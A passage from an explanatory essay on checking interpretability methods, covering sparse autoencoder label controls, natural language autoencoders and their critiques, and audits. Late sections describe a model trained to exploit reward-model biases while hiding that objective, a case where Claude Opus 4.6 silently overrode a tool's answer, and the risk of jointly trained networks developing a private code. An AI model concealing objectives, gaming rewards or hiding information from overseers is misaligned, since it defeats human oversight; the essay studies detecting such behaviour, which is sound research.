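| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders and that current tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. Across all models and layers, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two are equal, because each condition had only three runs. The label scores come from a single run.

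The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak negative control for labels. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder trains normally in this baseline. The decoder can also learn a good deal. If a true direction $f$ is at right angles to the random start $r$, the decoder can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. In the sparse-transformer study, an ordinary autoencoder's closest directions had an average similarity of only 0.465. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681, but that experiment did not include label scores.

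The frozen encoder is a better control for claims about activity, and its label scores were much lower. So the score depends on something the encoder learns. A minority of random activation patterns still get good labels, because a random combination of a trained model's activations may follow some theme in the text.

The same paper also tests four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that produced them.

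### Do better-labelled features work better?

If the parts with high scores were the ones a model really uses, changing them should have clearer effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 sparse autoencoders, covering three subject models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each autoencoder, they compared the average label score with a steering score. To steer a model, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote. A language model then gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the labelled concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

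The rankings of autoencoders by label quality and by steering performance agreed weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, this means that the autoencoder with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared among those with the most features active.

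The team then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This more than doubled the average steering score for each of the three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, though the scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Wang and colleagues report that the correlation with label scores then vanished (−0.069). But that figure is the correlation between label scores and the percentage improvement from selection. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room to improve in percentage terms, so the result doesn't show that labels are irrelevant among the best steering features.

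The first correlation is more informative. It suggests that label scores carry a little information about features' effects, but too little to justify a claim about any particular feature's role. A language model also rated the steered texts, so a misreading of the label could affect both scores.

### Comparing methods by their average scores

One could reasonably reply that a score doesn't need to certify individual features if it can rank the methods that produce them. Heap and colleagues call the usual measures "useful but insufficient proxies". The noise-input control shows that the score can detect a complete failure, and van der Ben and colleagues found that averages over many features were stable. The weak association between the score and steering also suggests that the rankings aren't arbitrary.

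This reply works if the question is which method's labels better predict activity on similar texts, but not if the question is which method finds more of what the model learned, because a method can raise its average score by finding more single-token features. The score can also fail to reveal a poor autoencoder. When Heap and colleagues trained very small autoencoders on Pythia-1b, with only 4 features active at a time, their explained variance was clearly worse than that of the normal autoencoders, but their label scores were close.

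### Which controls to run and how to read them

The right control depends on the claim, because it has to remove the thing claimed and leave as much as possible unchanged.

| Claim | Control | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The label helps predict when the feature is active | Give the judge another feature's label | The judge isn't relying on the label |
| The feature's activity follows a pattern in the text | Replace the input embeddings with noise | The score doesn't depend on the text |
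| The feature reflects something the subject model learned | Randomise the weights and train a new autoencoder | Patterns in the text are enough to produce the score |
| Training the autoencoder was necessary to find the feature | Freeze the encoder at random values | A random activation pattern can do as well |

Each control should use the same texts, explainer, judge, autoencoder settings and number of features as the main experiment, and several random seeds if possible. Random weights should ideally have the same magnitude as the trained weights. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, the step-0 models differed more from the trained ones than the re-randomised models did, and they suspect weight magnitude was the reason. A gap between a trained model and its step-0 version might therefore have little to do with learning.

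A team should report its average score, the control's average, the share of features that pass in each condition, and a measure of how simple the features are, such as their entropy. If the control's pass rate is $q$, the likelihood ratio for a pass is at most $1/q$, so readers can judge how much evidence a pass provides even if the team hasn't calculated it.

A small gap may be due to chance. The scores of the printed Pythia features have a standard deviation of about 0.115 within each of the trained and re-randomised versions. With 100 features in each condition and that much variation, the 95% margin on the difference between two averages is

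$$1.96 \times 0.115 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{100}} \approx 0.03$$

so a gap of 0.02 would be compatible with no difference at all. Scoring 400 features in each condition would halve the margin. If the gap remains small, the team can't use the average score as evidence of learned computation, though the model may still have learned a great deal.

An average can also hide the features that matter. Among the printed examples, 4 of the 16 trained features have both a score of at least 0.8 and an entropy of at least 0.4, while none of the 48 features from the re-randomised and noise-input versions do. Requiring both would separate the conditions much better than the score alone does. But these cut-offs were chosen by looking at the same few examples, so anyone using them would need to fix them in advance and test them on new features.

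## Checking an explanation by rebuilding the activation from it

Detection and simulation test whether a label predicts where a feature is active. A newer kind of check tests whether a model can rebuild an activation from its explanation. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system that uses this check, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement for general readers, starts from the problem that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check an explanation against the truth directly. Anthropic therefore trained a second model to rebuild the activation from the text and adopted a working definition: "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction."

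### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The method uses two further copies of the subject model. One copy becomes the verbalizer, the explainer in this system. It receives a fixed prompt in which an activation takes the place of one word, and it writes a few short paragraphs about what the activation contains. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, the judge, and keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It receives the explanation without the activation and estimates the original activation as a list of numbers.

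Write $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the explanation that the verbalizer $AV$ writes, and $AR(z)$ for the reconstruction. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The team scales every activation to length 1. The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

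$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between reconstructions and the original activations, the score is 0.7.

Without further training, copies of a language model can't serve as the verbalizer or the reconstructor. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The team therefore starts with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives a reconstruction score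 of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The prompt for these summaries asks Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

In the main phase, the two halves train together. The verbalizer writes explanations of an activation and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original, which makes it more likely to write similar explanations. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's current explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of the starting phase. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

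The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the starting phase, the explanations became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. The published explanations are in fluent English because of Claude's summaries and the penalty, so their fluency isn't evidence that they are accurate.

### Tests of what the explanations contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations around facts that they expected an activation to contain, such as a user's occupation when it can be inferred from the conversation. A grader checked whether the explanations revealed these facts. Performance rose during training for all three subject models, although some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so most of its success came from the starting phase. The team points out that a language model given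 the original text would probably also do well on these tasks.

Two networks that train together might also develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries information that no reader would notice. To look for such a code, the team reworded explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, then measured the reconstruction score again. The score fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but condensing also removes content.

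These tests can detect a code that depends on particular words or their order, but not a false description, because a paraphrase of a false sentence is still false. For example, if a verbalizer called exaggeration "sarcasm", the French translation "sarcasme" might lead the reconstructor to the same activation.

Many explanations contain false statements. One, written for a rhyming couplet about a carrot, quotes a line about a white jacket, but the prompt contains no such line. The rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

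The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA and judge each against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, the verbalizer's explanation of a passage on Korean historical records included a citation of the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

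The team then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy, and the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

Models therefore acted as judges in two of these tests. A grader model scored the evaluations with known answers, and Haiku 4.5 decided which claims counted as true before the reconstructor measured the effect of deleting them. The team found that Haiku 4.5 was generally reliable but made some mistakes. A shared misreading is less worrying here than with neuron labels, because anyone can check a claim about a text against the text. The paraphrase tests did not need a judge of truth because they compare two lists of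 numbers.

### Steering the model with an edited explanation

The reconstructor can also turn an edited explanation into an intervention. Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet about the carrot with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of that second line, the NLA explanation already mentions a rabbit many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$, and added it to the real activation at the line break:

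$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When it was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team counts the steering as successful about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. A more direct method, replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

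In another experiment, the user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt says that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team edited the explanation at one token of the system prompt to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and by more than steering in a random direction did. But the original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and it does not seem to be reproducible through the model's public interface.

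Both experiments have the advantage that the result is visible in the subject model's own output, so no other model has to interpret it.

### Identifying a state without describing it truly

In October 2026, the philosophers Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score measures the wrong thing. They say an explanation can identify an internal state, by giving enough information to pick it out from others, and can characterise it, by describing what it does. This distinction is close to the one between activity claims and role claims. The reconstructor just has to find the right activation, so it needs only the identifying information.

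In one example, an explanation has two clauses. The first associates the activation with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause already contains everything the reconstructor can use, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim that the reconstructor also ignores, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, doesn't change the score either.

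In practice the second clause will probably move the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the clause is then scored on where it moves the reconstruction, whether or not it is true. The squared error between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity.

| Second clause | Similarity to the real activation | Squared error | What strengthening the state should do |
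|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.20 | No prediction |
| The model is softening bad news (true) | 0.92 | 0.16 | Make bad news gentler |
| The model is making bad news sound worse (false) | 0.92 | 0.16 | Make bad news harsher |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class (false) | 0.89 | 0.22 | Change remarks about class |

The claim about social class lowers the score because its words make the rebuilt activation less like the original. The score can't distinguish between the two clauses about bad news, which share most of their vocabulary and might produce almost the same rebuilt activation. Strengthening the state and observing what the model writes would distinguish between them.

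This shows that a false clause can score as well as a true one, but not how often that happens. To address how often, Šekrst and Geld turn to the results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Šekrst and Geld note that the deletion test covered only claims about the text, so it tested no characterising clauses. They also argue that a score that measured truth would treat all false claims alike, but the reconstructor used false claims more when they were close to the subject.

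That second argument is weak because false claims can be partly true. Someone who wrongly says that a passage names a certain Joseon king still conveys that it is about Joseon Korea. A score that rewarded partial truth would produce the same ordering as one that rewarded closeness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence in the rate of false claims, which stayed flat with further training. They say it might have been expected to fall if false claims help the reconstructor less than true ones.

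### What steering and corroboration add

Šekrst and Geld accept the steering results, in which changing one descriptive word in an explanation changed what the model did, but they don't think the results answer this objection. In their view, the word "mouse" sends the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, which shows that the word picks out a state. Whether that state plays the role the explanation gives it is a separate question, which the team settled by steering the model and observing its output. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that led to the same region but described it wrongly.

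The rabbit explanation supports them. Much of it consists of invented verses and requests that were never in the prompt, and the edited version was no more accurate. Steering still worked because it needed only the difference between "rabbit" and "mouse". The experiment is good evidence for one role claim, that the state at the line break influences the rhyme. It does not support the explanation's other sentences, and the reconstruction score did not identify which sentence was correct.

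The reward experiment is harder to dismiss as a matter of vocabulary, because the edit swapped "reward" for "penalty" rather than inserting the desired answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the push acts like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state could then be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether information about the reward affects the choice, but it does matter if a report claims that the model is concealing a belief.

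Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a reconstruction score as proof of an explanation. They use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, and they back up each case study by other means:

- **Rhyme planning.** They steered the model, as described above.
- **Replies in the wrong language.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Explanations showed references to Russian well before the reply, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.
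- **A rigged calculator.** A tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, also showed a precomputed answer ending in 91. According to the graph, the model drew on both this answer and the tool's result when it replied, but more strongly on its own answer.

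The calculator case also shows the limits of such support. At the token where the model gave its answer, the explanations referred to deception. Because these references did not appear earlier, the team interpreted them as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. That interpretation is sensible, but the graph gives no evidence about deception either way. It supports only the account of where the reported number came from.

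### Better reconstruction with more unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training procedure on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026). They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model from another company, split each explanation into claims and compare them with the source text. The share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose as reconstruction improved. An index combining this share with the number of writing defects correlated with the reconstruction score at between 0.78 and 0.96.

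This disagrees with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported. The two studies used different subject models and judges, and Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Such a claim may be true of the activation, for instance if it describes something the model has inferred. But neither study found that training for better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful. Lek and colleagues also cite Zhang and Turner (2026), in which NLAs with different starting phases reached similar reconstruction accuracy but gave explanations that differed in plausibility. If that is right, much of what an explanation says can change with little effect on the score.

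The explanations were still useful. Given only an explanation, DeepSeek picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates more than 95% of the time. Even from an invented name, a reader can infer that the text is a biography and that a name comes next.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. That rules out two of the four possibilities. But right and left cancel out, so the average of the remaining directions is still zero. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with explanation $z$, the smallest expected error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

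$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

This equals 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. The reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to tell that right is correct, so the verbalizer receives credit for the word. The reward sums how much the explanation helps across many noise levels.

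| Subject model | NLA | Claims without support in the text | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| | Rerun of the standard method | 83.7% | 97.6% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| | Rerun of the standard method | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Rerun of the standard method | 81.3% | 96.0% |
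| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and lost little usefulness, but most of its claims still had no support in the text. Its reward still measures how well the explanation helps to recover the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may still favour unsupported wording.

### Finding the right activation and rejecting a false account

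A simple test of an explanation is to rebuild the activation from it and check whether the original is the closest match among many recorded activations. Chalnev (2026) did this in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* with a very similar system he had developed independently. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the original was the closest match 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. He wrote that this "mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good."

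An experiment from October 2026 supports his view. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and a set of everyday chatbot conversations. He had a language model edit the NLA's explanations slightly so that each contained a false claim, in one case by changing only "trademark" to "copyright". The right activation could be identified from a pool of 40 using the original explanation 95.0% of the time, and using the altered one 94.9% of the time. Success at this task therefore barely helps distinguish an original explanation from one with a planted error (the likelihood ratio is about 1.001).

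Denamganaï also tested whether comparing reconstructions with the real activation could distinguish the original explanation from alternatives. The reconstruction from the original explanation was closer to the real activation than those from explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of the explanation with one altered claim, it was closer only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. If 60.2% is the true rate, a single comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 0.602/0.398, or about 1.5.

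The geometry shows why the difference is so small. The reconstruction misses the real activation by about 22 degrees to begin with. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so the total error becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

This agrees with the 0.06-degree increase that Denamganaï measured for a false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much, so this measure scores an accurate paraphrase as worse than a false claim in the original wording.

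The result appears to go further than Šekrst and Geld, because the claims here were about the conversation, not the role of a state. An explanation as a whole can identify an activation even though the score is weak evidence about any single detail in the explanation.

However, the experiment depends on the NLA's original explanation being true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, apparently the same NLA used here, had no support in the text. If the original claim in a pair was also false, the reconstructor had no true claim to choose, and a result near chance doesn't show whether it can recognise one. Repeating the test with claims that people had first checked against the conversation would remove this doubt. The retrieval result is less affected, because altering a claim left the explanation just as good at finding its activation, whether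 or not the original claim was true.

### Whether the verbalizer only repeats nearby text

An activation carries a lot of information about the words just before it, so a verbalizer could do well by recovering those words and commenting on them, without reporting anything else the model computes. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and finds that it explains many of the apparent successes of activation oracles, which are related models that answer questions about activations. The paper adds that an oracle, being a capable language model, can sometimes work out an answer itself.

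NLA explanations sometimes quote the preceding text word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the explanations can't reproduce all of that text, because each explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

Better evidence comes from models that conceal something. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues used three copies of each of four open models. Each copy had learned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever using it. The three copies received identical prompts containing none of these words. The NLA's explanations contained a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of prompt token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

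In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs activations that no text had produced. They combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the explanation named the word that completes the analogy ("queen"). It did so 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizer might still have solved part of the analogy itself, since it is a full language model.

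Together these experiments make it very unlikely that text inversion explains everything an NLA produces. They support claims about what an activation contains. An explanation that contains "moon" shows that the secret word is in the activation, but a sentence about why the model is hiding the word would need its own test.

### Which kind of circularity this is

Writing the argument out in steps, as for GPT-4o-mini, shows where it relies on the NLA:

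1. Researchers recorded an activation of the subject model.
2. The verbalizer wrote an explanation of it.
3. Given only the explanation, the reconstructor came close to the recorded activation.
4. So the explanation carries information about the activation.
5. So what the explanation says about the activation is true.

The first four steps are sound. The recorded activation comes from the subject model and provides a separate check, like the dipstick Roxanne never used. A verbalizer that wrote irrelevant text would have scored near zero. The score is therefore not bootstrapping, even though both halves began as copies of the model they explain.

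The argument doesn't have premise circularity either, unless someone carelessly uses Anthropic's working definition of a "good" explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Under that definition, a high score can't be used as evidence that the explanations are good in some further sense.

The fifth step assumes that the reconstructor interprets words as people do and that a false explanation would have led it to produce a different activation. Its success with the verbalizer's explanations would usually support this assumption, but training produces that success whether or not the assumption is true. Suppose the verbalizer begins to write "sarcasm" for activations that encode exaggeration. The reconstructor learns from those explanations, so it comes to produce exaggeration activations when it receives the word "sarcasm". With GPT-4o-mini, a shared misreading was an unmeasured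 risk. Training the two halves of an NLA together also removes the disagreement that might have revealed one, which pushes the likelihood ratio between a correct explanation and a shared misreading towards 1. Their common origin adds to the problem, because both halves inherit the subject model's associations and learned from the same summaries by Claude.

Defending the fifth step by pointing to how well the two halves work together is therefore epistemically circular, because it relies on the NLA to show that the NLA is reliable. If someone repeated the test on fresh activations and cited another high score, that would be rule circularity, since they would again be inferring that the explanations are true from how well the activations can be rebuilt from them.

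Evidence from outside the jointly trained pair can remove part of the circularity. Denamganaï found that when a model that took no part in the training reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the way towards that of an unrelated explanation, which counts against a private vocabulary. But the rewording model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subject model itself, so it may share tendencies with both the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, scores explanations with a separate reconstructor as well as with the one trained alongside the verbalizer. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the pair trained together relies on conventions of its own.

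A separate reconstructor could remove the circularity without answering Šekrst and Geld's objection, because that reconstructor would also need only enough information to find the activation. It might rebuild the "sorry" state equally well from the claim that the model softens bad news or from the claim that it makes bad news sound worse.

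## Choosing a check that does not depend on the explainer model

Anyone choosing a check on an explainer can start by asking whether the result could be different if the explainer were wrong. The answer depends on the kind of error. When GPT-4o-mini judges its own "sarcasm" label, for example, the test is an independent check against the error about exclamation marks but not against the shared misreading. A useful check also has to fail more often when the explainer is wrong than when it is right, which a coin toss does not. A check that does this can be more informative than any number of passes from a judge that can't detect the error.

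### Changing the subject model and observing its output

Intervention is the standard way to test a claim about what role a feature plays. Šekrst and Geld use an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and got the answer "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. An attribution graph showed that a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the answer. This fits the two-step account but doesn't rule out the direct link, because the feature could be an association that plays no part in producing the answer.

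Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied on a direct link from Dallas, the answer should have stayed "Austin". If the Texas feature had stood for cowboys or hot weather, we would have no reason to expect the capital of another state. The model also answered "Sacramento" rather than "Los Angeles" or "California", which suggests that it uses the state represented by the feature to look up a capital.

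The features in the graph came from a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute model that imitates Haiku but has parts people can inspect. Šekrst and Geld point out that the graph describes the substitute, and that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. The substitute might go from Dallas to Texas to Austin while Haiku goes straight from Dallas to Austin. However, the researchers measured the intervention's effect in Haiku's own output. If the substitute had misrepresented Haiku, the predicted change would probably not have appeared there. The check is therefore partly independent of the substitute, although the features the researchers changed still belong to it.

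A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Some models contain backup components that take over when another stops working, so removing a component may change nothing even if the explanation of it is correct. Interventions are also laborious. According to Šekrst and Geld, the attribution graph for a single prompt took a great deal of human work, on top of training the substitute. A production model has millions of features, so a team can use this method only on a sample or on the few claims that matter most.

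### Circuits whose workings researchers already know

A team can also test an explainer on a model whose workings the team knows because it built them in. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of this kind. It contains 84 circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. The circuits have 163 components in all. Each component is either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP, which processes each token separately.

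Each circuit began as a short program. A compiler turned it into a transformer, which earlier researchers retrained to make its weights more like an ordinary model's while preserving each component's function. Khan and colleagues used the programs to describe every component and assign it one of five role tags. In one circuit, the model calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

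The team also built HYVE, an agent that uses a language model to explain circuits. HYVE receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activations, proposes a role, writes code for an intervention, and decides whether the result supports the proposal. It can try up to three proposals per component. To test the MLP that marks each "x", for example, HYVE can swap the MLP's activations between "x" and another token, then check whether the output changes as if the tokens had been swapped.

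| Language model running HYVE | Correct role tags | Quality of role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores look better than they are because an agent that always chose the most common tag, which applies to 72 of the 163 components, would score 0.44. The role descriptions are a harder test, and the best model received only 59% of the available marks.

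GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions, although both were also among the models under test. Khan and colleagues limited the risk of favouritism by counting the lower of the two scores, and human ratings of 68 descriptions agreed well with those lower scores. The judges compared each description with one based on the original program, so they could misread either text but did not decide what the component did.

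A good score still doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. On 31 of the tasks, the team compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Both agents described the overall task equally well (0.767), but Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the subject model and guessed the task from the examples. An agent that guesses well on simple programs may fail on a circuit whose purpose isn't obvious from its inputs and outputs.

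#### From planted circuits to a natural one

Khan and colleagues tested whether HYVE works on an ordinary model by giving it a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Nobody had planted this circuit, so the team ran its own interventions to work out the roles of the circuit's ten components. Three people then rated HYVE's descriptions.

| Language model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
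|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the planted circuits by a small margin, but by far the worst of the natural one. It often relied on the logit lens, which shows what word an intermediate state would produce if the model stopped there. Some components of the addition circuit seem to point to the answer under the logit lens, and Gemini described them as causes of the answer even though removing them makes little difference.

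One circuit with ten components can't establish a general ranking of the three models, but it does show that a good score on planted circuits doesn't guarantee good explanations of natural ones. The planted circuits average about two components each and lack some of the addition circuit's complications, such as backup heads. A low score on planted circuits is more informative than a high one, because an explainer that fails on simple programs is unlikely to do better on messier ones.

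### Finding an objective that a model was trained to hide

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, so auditors' findings could be checked against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to test whether NLAs help with such an audit.

The first stage of training used invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, the study found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The second stage trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

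An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the model, read NLA explanations or sparse autoencoder features, and search the training data. An audit succeeded if the final report established that the model had learned that its odd behaviour matched documented biases of reward models, rather than only identifying the chocolate in the recipes.

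Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. The technology site Noqta puts the success rate at 12% to 15% with NLAs and below 3% for the baselines. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives the same range and calls it four to five times the baseline rate. Both presumably took their figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

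At these rates, an unsuccessful audit says little about whether a model is hiding something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such an objective, and suppose the agent never reports one that isn't there. If the agent finds a real objective 15% of the time, a report of nothing lowers the probability only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.46$$

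A positive report could be much stronger evidence if agents rarely report the same objective in models that don't have it. Measuring how often they do requires auditing models in which nobody has planted anything.

#### How independent the audit was

The developers knew the right answer from the way they had trained the model, so no explainer had to supply it. They still needed a grader to decide whether a report contained it. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric from earlier work, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change is reasonable, since an auditor can discover the truth without seeing the training data, but it favors the type of evidence an NLA provides. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude agreed with them, then used that version for all the runs. Human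 graders who didn't know which tools each agent had used would be a stronger check.

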